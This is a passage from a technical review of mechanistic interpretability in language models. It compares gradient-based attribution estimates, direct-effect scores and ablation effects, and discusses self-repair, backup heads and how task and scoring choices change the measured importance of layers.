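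To ablate the component, they record its output in an intact run, then subtract that output from the inputs of all later MLPs. The output remains in the residual stream, so later attention sublayers and the final conversion to logits still receive it. In a separate test, they subtract it only from the inputs of later attention sublayers. Each test therefore disables the component only partly. They measure the damage as the rise in perplexity on 200 other sentences.

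The table gives the Spearman correlations between score and damage for five Pythia models.

| Parameters | Components tested | MLP channel, within layers | MLP channel, pooled | Attention channel, within layers | Attention channel, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 56 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 410 million | 116 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 1.4 billion | 116 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
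| 2.8 billion | 156 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 6.9 billion | 156 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The within-layer correlation is the stricter test because it holds the set of later components fixed. In the pooled data, a component in layer 2 tends to rank higher on both measures than one in layer 20, because its score sums more terms and cutting the channel disturbs more of the model.

Even the within-layer figures may be somewhat inflated. The five components from each layer spanned the range of scores, which makes them easier to rank than five chosen at random. A layer's MLP is also likely to have a much larger output than any single head. If every sample included the MLP, and the MLP always had both the highest score and the largest effect, the average rho would be 0.5 even with the other four components in random order. Under the same assumption, an average of 0.86 would correspond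 to about 0.72 among those four.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the attention correlations are lower because the effect on attention patterns is less direct. Another possible reason is that the attention score covers only the component's effect on keys, while the ablation also removes its contribution to queries and values. A component that matters mainly through the values could have a low score even if performance drops a lot when the channel is ablated.

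### Estimating an ablation from a gradient

A gradient can estimate the effect of a particular intervention. Let a be a component's output, δ the change that the intervention makes to it, and M the outcome, such as the logit of the right answer. The true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). A Taylor expansion gives

M(a + δ) = M(a) + g · δ + ½ δᵀ H δ + …

where g is the gradient of M with respect to a, and H contains the second derivatives. Ignoring everything after g · δ leaves the first-order estimate:

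effect ≈ g · δ

One backward pass gives the gradient g with respect to every component's output a. Attribution patching uses these gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each output with its value from another prompt, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole model. Activation patching measures each effect by making the replacement and running the model. For an ablation that sets the output to zero, the change δ is −a, so the estimate is −g · a.

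The estimate is exact if M is a straight line between a and a + δ. If M is curved, the estimate can be too high or too low. For example, M could be the probability of the right answer, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which is an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends.

| Change in a | True change in probability | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 0 | −0.48 | −0.07 |
| From 0 to 4 | +0.48 | +1.00 |

At 4 the curve is nearly flat, so the gradient greatly underestimates the damage from removing the component. At 0 the curve is steepest, and the gradient overestimates the benefit of restoring the component so much that it gives a predicted probability of 1.5. An estimate can therefore depend heavily on whether the researcher takes the gradient in the intact run or the altered one.

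The gradient-based method fails completely with some outcomes, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered and intact models' predictions. This divergence has its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed. Its gradient at that point is therefore zero, and so is the estimate for every component, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

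### How accurate the gradient estimates are

Syed and colleagues made an early comparison of gradient-based estimates with measured effects, using edges (the connections from one component to another) in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained 27 per cent of the variance in the measured effects (R² = 0.27, a correlation of 0.52). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded from this that the gradient makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But a correlation of 0.52 produces a slope of about 0.5 when the estimates and the measured effects have the same spread, so the slope isn't evidence of a general overestimate. They did find overestimates in the few outlying edges that they examined individually.

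In newer language models, agreement depends strongly on the type of sublayer. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) used 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification, where the model completes a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" with the name "Anna". They swapped the names to produce the replacement activations. The table shows how well the ordinary gradient and their modified version correlate (Pearson) with the measured effects.

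| Model | Attention, gradient | Attention, RelP | MLP, gradient | MLP, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |
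| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |

The ordinary gradient was accurate for attention outputs in six of the eight models, but for MLP outputs only in Gemma. Much of the error in GPT-2 small seems to come from the first MLP, for which linear estimates are known to be unstable. One extreme value can badly distort a Pearson correlation, so the gradient may have been much more accurate for the other MLPs. Rank correlations, or Pearson correlations without the first layer, would show whether it was.

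Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' modification treats some of the model's nonlinear parts as linear. For example, it holds constant the factor by which each normalisation step rescales its input. The modification greatly improved the MLP estimates without extra forward or backward passes. Correlations were still only about 0.6 in the largest model, Qwen2-7B, so good results in small models don't guarantee good results in larger ones.

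Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the error comes more from the response of the rest of the network than from the curvature of the component's own activation function. The curvature measured through the whole network was between 2 and 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature made them worse.

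They also measured the error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, this error was between 7 and 69 per cent. It was 15 to 22 per cent for indirect object identification and 42 to 69 per cent for factual recall. The two tasks used different replacements, a swapped name for indirect object identification and a random word for factual recall, but this may not fully explain the difference. A third task, completing a range of years, also used random words, and its error was lower than that for factual recall in all three models tested on both.

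Adding the second-order term, ½ δᵀ H δ, directly tests whether curvature causes the error. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the error on indirect object identification from 19.8 to 8.4 per cent, and dividing the change in activation into five steps reduced it to 3.5 per cent. On factual recall, the five-step version reduced the error only from 53.2 to 48.7 per cent. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error on indirect object identification, because the change was too large for a second-order expansion to describe.

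Across all attention heads, Kendall's tau between the ordinary estimates and the measured effects ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, so between 68 and 86 per cent of pairs of heads were in the right order. The estimates were better at finding the most important heads. In GPT-2, they identified 19 of the 20 heads with the largest effects on indirect object identification. However, they underestimated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and so ranked it 27th instead of 7th.

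The same contrast appears in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares gradient-based estimates with measured effects for single heads and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.983 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.60. The 20 heads with the highest estimates included 19 of the 20 with the largest measured effects. The model has 5,120 heads, and if most of them have almost no effect, their order is largely arbitrary. The gradient is excellent here for selecting a few important heads, but it would be a poor guide to which of the remaining heads matters least. The measured intervention restores a head's normal output in a corrupted prompt, so the result doesn't show that the gradient also predicts the damage from setting the head's output to zero in an ordinary prompt.

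Estimated effects sometimes barely correlate with measured ones. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instruction, for example by changing "left" to "right" or deleting the text, and then restored the original activations in selected layers. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and measured effects of restoring layers had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 and a Spearman correlation of 0.97. In π0.5, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.10. Based on the p-values, the π0.5 correlations come from about 60 data points, so the true Pearson correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.33, still far below GR00T's 0.95.

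Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that errors accumulate as a change passes through more layers, and that instructions with reversed directions cause a sudden, threshold-like response in π0.5. In several layers, the estimated effect of these instructions was close to zero while the measured effect was strongly negative. Leaving them out raised the Spearman correlation to 0.25 but left the Pearson correlation at 0.10, so they explain only a small part of the failure. Wulff and Cangelosi did not test whether errors accumulate across layers, and the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to identify a cause.

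Measuring a sample of the effects is one way to detect such failures. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) also uses the sample to correct the remaining estimates, with 256 exact measurements per layer for MLP neurons. This gives up some of the compute savings but doesn't rely on the gradient being accurate in a new model.

*LAYERIF* (Askari, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) also uses gradients, to compute influence scores that estimate how well trained each layer is. It evaluates the scores by using them to decide how much to prune each layer and how many extra trainable modules to give it, which doesn't test whether the scores predict the damage from disabling a layer.

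### Why the correlations are higher than for accuracy

Hinostroza and colleagues' correlations between the cosine score and accuracy had magnitudes of only 0.15 to 0.46. Gate-Norm being a better score is unlikely to fully explain the difference from Saikumar and Varghese's results, because the missing correlation between the cosine score and perplexity in their data must be at least 0.56. Something about the setting probably matters too, whether the outcome, the choice of layers, the model or the removal of attention alone.

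Perplexity may be easier to predict because it is less coarse than accuracy. As Saikumar and Varghese removed more attention sublayers from LLaMA-13B v1 by Gate-Norm, perplexity rose steadily, but accuracy on RTE, a test with only 277 questions, was 66.8 per cent after four removals, 63.9 after eight and 69.3 after sixteen. A score can't predict fluctuations of this kind. Coarseness is a plausible explanation, but nobody in these studies has tested it by correlating one score with both outcomes for the same set of single ablations.

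Including the first and last layers is a weaker explanation. Hinostroza and colleagues left out two layers at each end, while Saikumar and Varghese included all 40. If Gate-Norm ranked those four end layers perfectly, as the four most important, and put the other 36 in random order, Spearman's rho would average only 0.27. To reach 0.85 overall, the middle 36 would still need a rho of about 0.79. For the interaction scores, the within-layer correlations are a direct test because they compare components at the same depth, and they remain high.

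Much of the agreement in the other two cases probably arises because the score and the ablation involve the same mechanism. The interaction score measures how strongly later sublayers read a component's output, and the ablation removes exactly that output from their inputs. Disabling the component everywhere would be a more independent test, because it would also remove the component's direct contribution to the logits. Chen and colleagues could also check whether the length of each component's output vector predicts the performance loss equally well.

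By design, gradient estimates use the same prompts, replacement values and outcome as the measurement, so a high correlation means that the approximation is accurate for that intervention. Zhang and Wang's corrections support this interpretation, since adding the missing curvature usually brings the estimate closer to the measured effect. But an accurate estimate also reproduces any fault in the intervention, so if the replacement activations are misleading, the estimate will be too.

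## Direct contribution to the output compared with the effect of ablation

A gradient estimate is meant to predict the full effect of an ablation, including changes in later layers. A direct-contribution score measures only what a component itself adds directly to the logits. The two often differ because later components change their output when an earlier one is missing. These changes frequently offset the damage, so removing a component that contributes a lot to the answer can reduce performance only slightly.

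### Direct and total effects

The final conversion to logits normalises the residual stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Applied to a single sublayer's output, a, the same conversion gives its direct effect on the logit of token t:

a · w_t / σ

where w_t is the token's column, adjusted for the normalisation step's learned weights, and σ is the number by which that step divided the final vector in the intact run. If a is (3, 1), w_t is (1, 0.5) and σ is 2, the sublayer contributes 1.75 to the token's logit. Only outputs at the last token position have a direct effect on the next token. An output at an earlier position can influence the prediction only if a later attention head moves the information across.

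An ablation measures the total effect. If σ stays the same, this is

total effect = change in the component's own direct effect + changes in the direct effects of later components

Ablation changes the component's own contribution by roughly its direct effect with the sign reversed, since a replacement output from an unrelated prompt rarely favours the same token. It also changes what later components contribute. Some depend on the original output and contribute less without it, which makes the drop larger than the direct effect. Others contribute more, which makes the drop smaller, and an ablation measures only the net result of all these changes.

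### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues compared direct effects with ablation effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they calculated every sublayer's direct effect on the top-ranked token, then ablated the sublayer by substituting its outputs from 15 other prompts and recorded the change in that token's logit.

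For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the direct effect implied. The researchers had expected it to do at least as much, because ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures also correlated poorly except in late layers. Ablating early sublayers had a large total effect, but their direct effect was almost zero because they influence the output through later layers. Very late sublayers have few layers after them that can respond to the ablation, so their total effect is close to their direct effect.

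McGrath and colleagues recalculated the direct effects of all later sublayers after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, which they called the Hydra effect. In the intact model, many late MLPs lowered the logit of the top-ranked token, which they called erasure. These MLPs lowered it less when the attention sublayer that promoted the token was ablated.

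They then added up the later changes on each prompt and compared the sum with the ablated sublayer's direct effect. For attention sublayers, the relationship was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance in the downstream changes. Later components compensated more on prompts where layer 23's attention had contributed more. The 92 per cent figure measures how predictable this compensation was, not how much of the loss was restored, which was about 70 per cent in the middle layers. Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLPs erasing less, rather than from other attention sublayers, which played a larger part after ablations in earlier layers.

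Even fairly predictable compensation can weaken the correlation between direct and total effects. Suppose later components restore 70 per cent of the loss on average. If the direct effect explains 92 per cent of the variance in the amount restored, the correlation between direct and total effects across prompts is about 0.82. If it explains only half of the variance, the correlation is 0.39. Compensation cancels most of the drop that the direct effect predicts, so unpredictable variation makes up much more of what is left.

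Wang and colleagues had already found similar behaviour in GPT-2 small and suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would reward a model for being robust to losing them, but did not test this.

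### How compensation reverses a ranking

Suppose component A contributes 2.0 to the logit of the right answer and component B contributes 1.0. If later components restore 70 per cent of A's contribution when A is ablated, and none of B's when B is ablated, then ablating A lowers the logit by 0.6 and ablating B lowers it by 1.0. Ablation therefore ranks B above A, the reverse of their order by direct contribution.

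| Component | Direct contribution | Restored after ablation | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Compensation would not change the ranking if it restored the same share of each contribution. If later components restored 70 per cent of both, the drops would be 0.6 and 0.3, and A would still come first. A direct-contribution score therefore ranks components wrongly only if the share restored differs enough between them, or if they also have important indirect effects.

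Two different arrangements can also produce the same drop of 0.6. In one, a backup component is inactive until A is ablated and then supplies 1.4. In the other, a later component subtracts 1.4 from A's contribution in the intact model and stops doing so when A is ablated.

| Arrangement | Later component, intact | Total, intact | Later component, without A | Total, without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
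| Backup | 0 | 2.0 | +1.4 | 1.4 |
| Erasure | −1.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

In the backup case, A supplies 2.0 in the intact model, so the ablation understates its role. In the erasure case, the two components together never contribute more than 0.6, so the ablation correctly measures A's net effect and the direct score overstates it. The ablation is therefore not necessarily wrong when it shows a small drop for a component with a large direct effect. McGrath and colleagues illustrate both cases with toy models in which the compensation is complete and the drop is zero.

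### Single heads and the normalisation step

McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention sublayers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text, using up to a million tokens per model. They define self-repair as a head's direct effect on the logit minus the drop in the logit when the head is ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

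Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and LLaMA models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the logit of the correct token. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects, but they had no clear relationship to the change in the logit after ablation. Averages don't show this variation. Because of it, a researcher can't correct direct effects by assuming that the model restores a fixed share of the lost contribution.

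Some heads showed self-repair even though no attention or MLP sublayer came after them. The cause was the final normalisation step. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream vector shorter, so the step divides it by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If the divisor is S in the intact run and S' after the ablation, the change in the logit is

(S/S' − 1) × original logit + (S/S') × change in the head's direct effect

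Suppose the original logit is 15 and the head contributes 0.5. If ablating the head reduces the normalisation divisor from S to S', with S/S' = 1.02, the remaining contributions grow from 14.5 to 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The change of about 2 per cent in the divisor hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though every other component's output is unchanged.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They counted negative percentages as zero and capped the rest at 100, and they treat the result as only a rough indication. They also say that rescaling accounts for up to 30 per cent of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restored 60 per cent of a head's direct effect, and rescaling alone restored 30 per cent, rescaling would account for half of the self-repair.

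They traced another part of the self-repair to individual MLP neurons that normally erase a head's contribution. In LLaMA-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP restored at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But the neurons involved differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent of the tokens studied, so there is no small, fixed set of repair neurons to switch off.

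Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured the shortfall for even smaller components, namely single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, Oskin removed the components with the largest direct contributions to a prediction. Removing 4 components lowered the predicted token's logit by 42 per cent of their summed contributions, removing 16 lowered it by 50 per cent, and removing 64 lowered it by 47 per cent. Oskin attributes the rest to self-repair. The figures presumably include the effect of rescaling, since they use the raw logit. In the released GPT-2, rescaling distorts raw logits so badly that the ratio of measured to predicted loss is negative. Oskin therefore prefers to measure the margin between the logits of the predicted token and the highest-scoring alternative, because any change common to both cancels out.

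Direct contributions were still a good guide to which components mattered as a group. Removing the 128 largest contributors changed nearly every prediction in Oskin's model, while removing 128 random components changed at most 5 per cent. Scores that overestimate the loss by a factor of two can therefore still be used to identify the components whose removal changes the answer.

### Backup heads and suppression heads

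The best-studied case of compensation is GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the name-completion task described earlier. Three name mover heads copy the right name to the output. Two negative heads lower that name's logit, and eight backup heads copy the name more strongly when the name movers are ablated.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain what the stronger negative head, head 7 of layer 10, does on ordinary text. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. The head finds the earlier "love" and lowers that token's logit, which makes "war" more likely. If a researcher removes the components that predicted "love", the head has nothing to suppress. The lost prediction and the lost suppression then partly cancel, as a side effect of what the head normally does.

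Negative and backup heads both offset the loss of the name movers. When the name movers predict a name, negative heads attend to it more and lower its logit, while backup heads attend to it less and so raise its logit less. Without the name movers, the negative heads suppress the name less and the backup heads copy it more. McDougall and colleagues calculated that the two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair by later heads on this task.

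*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the contributions of all the heads to the difference between the logits of the right name and the other name, before and after setting the three name movers' outputs to zero.

| Heads | Intact model | Without name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |
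| Measured difference between the names | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

Ablating the heads that supplied nearly all of the model's preference for the right name reduced that preference by only 11 per cent. Gong and colleagues say the drop is small because the backup heads compensate. But their figures show that the backups provided slightly less than half of the compensating increase, and the remaining heads, including the two negative ones, provided the rest. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that reduced suppression was a large part of the repair.

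Rescaling does not explain most of the backups' response. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors at their values from the intact model, the backups' ablation effects still grew about 80 per cent as much as they did when the divisors could change.

Importance scores computed in the intact model are poor at finding backup components. Suppose the logit is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 when the main component works and 0 when it is missing, and b is the backup's output. When q is 1, changing b does not affect the logit, so the backup's ablation effect and gradient are both zero, as they would be for a useless component. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly inactive backup can match an irrelevant component on activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based only on these three can distinguish the two.

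Their solution is to ablate every candidate twice, once in the intact model and once without the name movers, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. Ranking heads by this growth put about six of the eight backups in the top 20, while ranking them by their ordinary ablation effect put none there. The method requires the researcher to know the main components already, and it was less accurate in twelve tests with other groups of heads and prompts, where the average rank correlation between the growth score and the repair that each head carried was only 0.12.

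### Counterweights that are already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation is a fixed opposing influence that operates all the time, and that ablation merely removes what it was opposing. The word "backup" suggests instead a component that waits for a failure. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish the two accounts because it compares only two states, so they weakened the signal in steps.

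Their task was to judge whether a statement is true or false, and they used four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model they found a core of one or two MLP neurons responsible for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They paired every true statement with a matching false one and set the core to values between those it took on the two statements. A dose λ of 1 leaves the core unchanged, 0 puts it halfway and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later component supported the right verdict at every dose and fitted a straight line:

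contribution = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the component contributes when the core is neutral. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which supports the answer more as the core's signal weakens, and one with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on. One neuron in Gemma has a γ of −0.73 and doesn't switch on at any particular point. On the fitted line, averaged over true and false statements, it contributes −0.94 in the intact model, −0.22 with a neutral core and +0.51 with a reversed one.

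Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The test did not check whether the response was straight, so these counts support a linear law less strongly than they seem to. The lines predicted the half doses fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variance depending on the model. But a curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error, so the response is only approximately linear. The half doses also lie between doses that the researchers had used for the fit, and the line fails beyond a fully reversed signal, where the response flattens.

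Ahmad and colleagues also studied only one task, and only at the token where the model gives its verdict. They chose components whose weights visibly promote or suppress words related to truth, so we can't assume that the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays holds for components in general.

They also tested the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small. Of the ten later heads that the intervention could reach, seven followed the law, and all seven acted as counterweights. From this they conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of an influence already present in the intact model.

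The disagreement with the backup account is partly about terminology. Gong and colleagues describe one backup head, head 6 of layer 10, whose direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers were removed. A researcher could equally say that the head's contribution is 0.21 by default and that the name movers reduce it by 0.14. In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, the head would then be a counterweight, although it favours the right name with or without the name movers.

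Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs in four equal steps and measured the extra damage from ablating a backup head. The extra damage rose gradually, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, with no sign of a threshold. The backups together contributed 0.567 even in the intact model, so Gong and colleagues exaggerate in calling them "dormant".

The studies conflict over how strongly the backup heads respond. In Ahmad and colleagues' results, the negative head in layer 10 has a slope of −0.89, while the slopes of all seven backup heads they could test add up to only −0.32. Head 6 of layer 10, whose contribution tripled in Gong and colleagues' experiment, has a slope of −0.012, which is not reliably different from zero. The same is true of another backup head, but both slopes become reliable when the intact reference is defined differently.

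The interventions may explain the difference. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers' output entirely. Ahmad and colleagues changed only the part that differs between two prompts with the names exchanged, so whatever the two outputs share remained, even at a dose of zero. If a backup head responds to a general signal that some head has already copied a name, exchanging the names would barely change its response. Rushing and Nanda suggest a signal of this kind, in which several heads can perform the same task and the first to do it sends the later ones a signal that the task is complete.

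Two other findings suggest that backup heads respond to more than the predicted name. McDougall and colleagues edited the input to later heads to remove the part of the name movers' output that directly promotes the right name, and most backup heads hardly changed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares fully ablating retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, with removing their direct contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads. Backup heads contributed more after the full ablation but not after the partial removal. Suppression heads suppressed less after the partial removal. The counterweight account therefore seems right for suppression heads and at best incomplete for backup heads.

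Ahmad and colleagues also found that the weights can be used to partly predict which components will respond to an ablation. They measured how closely the direction the core writes matches the directions a later component reads. This alignment had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of γ, depending on the model. It can't show whether γ is positive or negative, so it doesn't predict whether the component will reduce the damage or add to it.

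### Interpreting a small drop

When an ablation causes only a small drop, the model performs nearly as well without that component on those inputs, as long as the other components are intact. The size of the drop is what matters to an engineer who wants to delete one component, because the later components will compensate in the smaller model too. A large direct contribution is no reason to keep a component that the model can replace. However, the engineer can't assume that the replacement will still be available after further deletions.

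A small drop in performance after ablation has several possible explanations. The component may contribute nothing, a backup may have replaced it, a later component may have been cancelling its contribution, or the normalisation step may have enlarged everything else. Recalculating the later components' direct effects after the ablation helps to distinguish these cases. A backup's positive contribution grows, a cancelling component's negative contribution shrinks, and normalisation rescales all contributions by the same factor.

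Freezing the later components shows whether their response prevented the damage. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the eight backup heads at their original outputs. The difference between the two names' logits fell by a further 0.57, twice the 0.28 drop from removing the name movers alone. The backups' direct contribution had grown by 1.11, so freezing them lowered the difference by only about half as much as that growth would lead one to expect. Other components may have compensated for the freeze.

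Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is often tolerable when researchers only want to find the components involved in a task, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. Self-repair is most likely to cause errors for components near the cut-off. With a threshold of 0.8 logits, a researcher using ablation would keep component B from the earlier example and discard A, even though A contributes twice as much.

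## How the measured drop depends on the task and the way it is scored

Removing the same layer can cause very different drops in performance, depending on which questions the model answers and how researchers grade them. This limits every test of an importance score, because a score can agree with the measured drop only as far as repeated measurements of the drop agree with each other. Some of the disagreement between measurements is sampling noise, which more questions would reduce. The rest comes from real differences in what the tasks and grading methods require of the model.

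### Differences between tasks

When Hinostroza and colleagues removed layer 14 from OLMo, the model lost about 41 per cent of its above-chance performance on MathInstruct and about 1 per cent on CodeAlpaca. Removing layer 23 from Mistral raised above-chance performance by about 25 per cent on MathInstruct and lowered it by about 6 per cent on CodeAlpaca. If the full model's accuracy were 40 per cent and guessing scored zero, a 41 per cent loss would lower accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

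In *What Matters in Transformers?*, by contrast, He, Sun and colleagues (2024) plotted cosine scores for web text, general instructions, code and mathematics, and concluded from them that importance is largely independent of the task.

Both observations can be true because the cosine score averages over about a million tokens per dataset, and a layer may turn the vectors by similar amounts on code and mathematics even if only the mathematical answers depend on it. Stability across tasks is also not evidence that a score is right. A layer's index, for example, is the same for every task, but that doesn't show that it measures importance.

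Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, found a similar contrast in OPT-66B. They ranked its 4,608 attention heads by a gradient-based score on each of 14 tasks, and the rankings correlated positively between every pair of tasks. All the correlations were significant at p < 0.01, but with so many heads, a rank correlation of 0.04 would be enough for that. They also removed single MLPs and measured the change in accuracy directly. Removing certain MLPs raised or lowered accuracy by up to 20 points on two of the tasks, WSC and MultiRC, and they left the cause for later work.

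Mathematical tasks seem unusually sensitive to ablation. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) describes an experiment that skips the attention sublayers in a model's top layers. In some cases, the models still did surprisingly well at naming capital cities, answering questions about a passage and summarising news, but they always fell to chance on mathematical exercises. One suggested reason is that every token of an exercise matters to the answer, so the model has to keep attending to earlier tokens through to the top layers.

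### How much of the variation is noise

An accuracy p measured on n questions has a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n]. For 500 questions and an accuracy of 50 per cent, that is 2.2 points. A drop compares two models on the same questions, so only the questions whose result changes matter. If b answers go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the drop is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

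√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

If removing a layer changes 40 of 500 answers from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, accuracy drops by 2 percentage points. The standard error is 1.7 points, so the true drop could easily be zero.

By this standard, the largest differences between tasks are real. A loss of 16 points on 500 questions would be about eight standard errors, too large to explain by selecting the most striking of several hundred results. The smaller differences are less certain. If Mistral's accuracy on CodeAlpaca were 40 per cent, its 6 per cent loss there would be only 2.4 points. It is therefore fairly certain that layer 23 harms Mistral on MathInstruct, but not that it helps on CodeAlpaca.

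Correcting for chance makes the noise larger relative to the score. LLaMA-3-8B scores 73.6 per cent on Winogrande, where random guessing scores 50 per cent, so an error of 1.7 points is about 7 per cent of the model's 23.6-point margin over chance.

Hinostroza and colleagues also tested whether a layer's importance varies more between tasks when measured by accuracy drop than by cosine score. They standardised both measures, calculated each layer's variance across the ten datasets and compared the variances with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The accuracy drops varied more in all three models (p ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁷). But sampling noise raises the variance of the accuracy drops and barely affects a cosine score averaged over a million tokens. The test could therefore give the same result even if each layer's importance were the same on all ten datasets.

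A better check would be to measure each layer's drop separately on two halves of each dataset. If the drops differ much more between datasets than between halves of the same dataset, the task is responsible. Their closest test compared sample sizes in LLaMA-3-8B, where the pattern of drops from about 500 samples looked much like that from 3,000. They judged this by eye, and if the 500 samples were among the 3,000, some resemblance was inevitable.

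On the web text and instruction datasets, they scored only the last token of each text. Scoring every token would have given far more data and reduced the noise without running the models again, but the drop would then have measured prediction in general rather than prediction at the end of an answer.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

In the multiple-choice tests described so far, the researcher takes the most probable option as the model's answer, whereas in a generation test the model has to write the answer.

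Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge and reasoning. They scored the models by the likelihood of each option, by the likelihood of the answer as a continuation of the text, and by free generation. Under both likelihood methods, removing the earliest layers caused most of the damage. Under generation, removing middle and later layers also caused substantial drops. An importance score that only picked out the first few layers would therefore look good under likelihood scoring but poor under generation.

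They present these results as curves and give no correlation between the methods, so the size of the disagreement is unclear. Their other experiments show how much the drops can differ, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Test | Model | Scoring | Largest drops | Most sensitive layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a value stored under a key | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | Up to 80 | The first few |
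| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | Up to 30 | Early |
| MathQA (mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | Up to 6 | Early and middle |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Qwen3-8B | Generation | Over 50 | Several, including 6, 23 and 35 |

The GSM8K test differs from the others in task, scoring and model, so the table can't separate the effect of scoring from the effect of the task. Layer 35 is Qwen3-8B's last layer, so removing it may disrupt the output in general rather than the reasoning. The MMLU comparison is better evidence about scoring because the questions stay the same.

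In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined why the scoring matters. They removed half of Qwen3-8B's individual weights instead of whole layers, then tested it on the same questions in several formats and nine languages. The model lost 21 per cent of its available performance when it had to generate the answer unaided, 10 per cent when the prompt listed four options, and 5 per cent when it only had to rank the options by likelihood. On 28 per cent of the questions that the full model got right both by generating the answer and by picking it, the pruned model could still pick the answer but no longer generate it.

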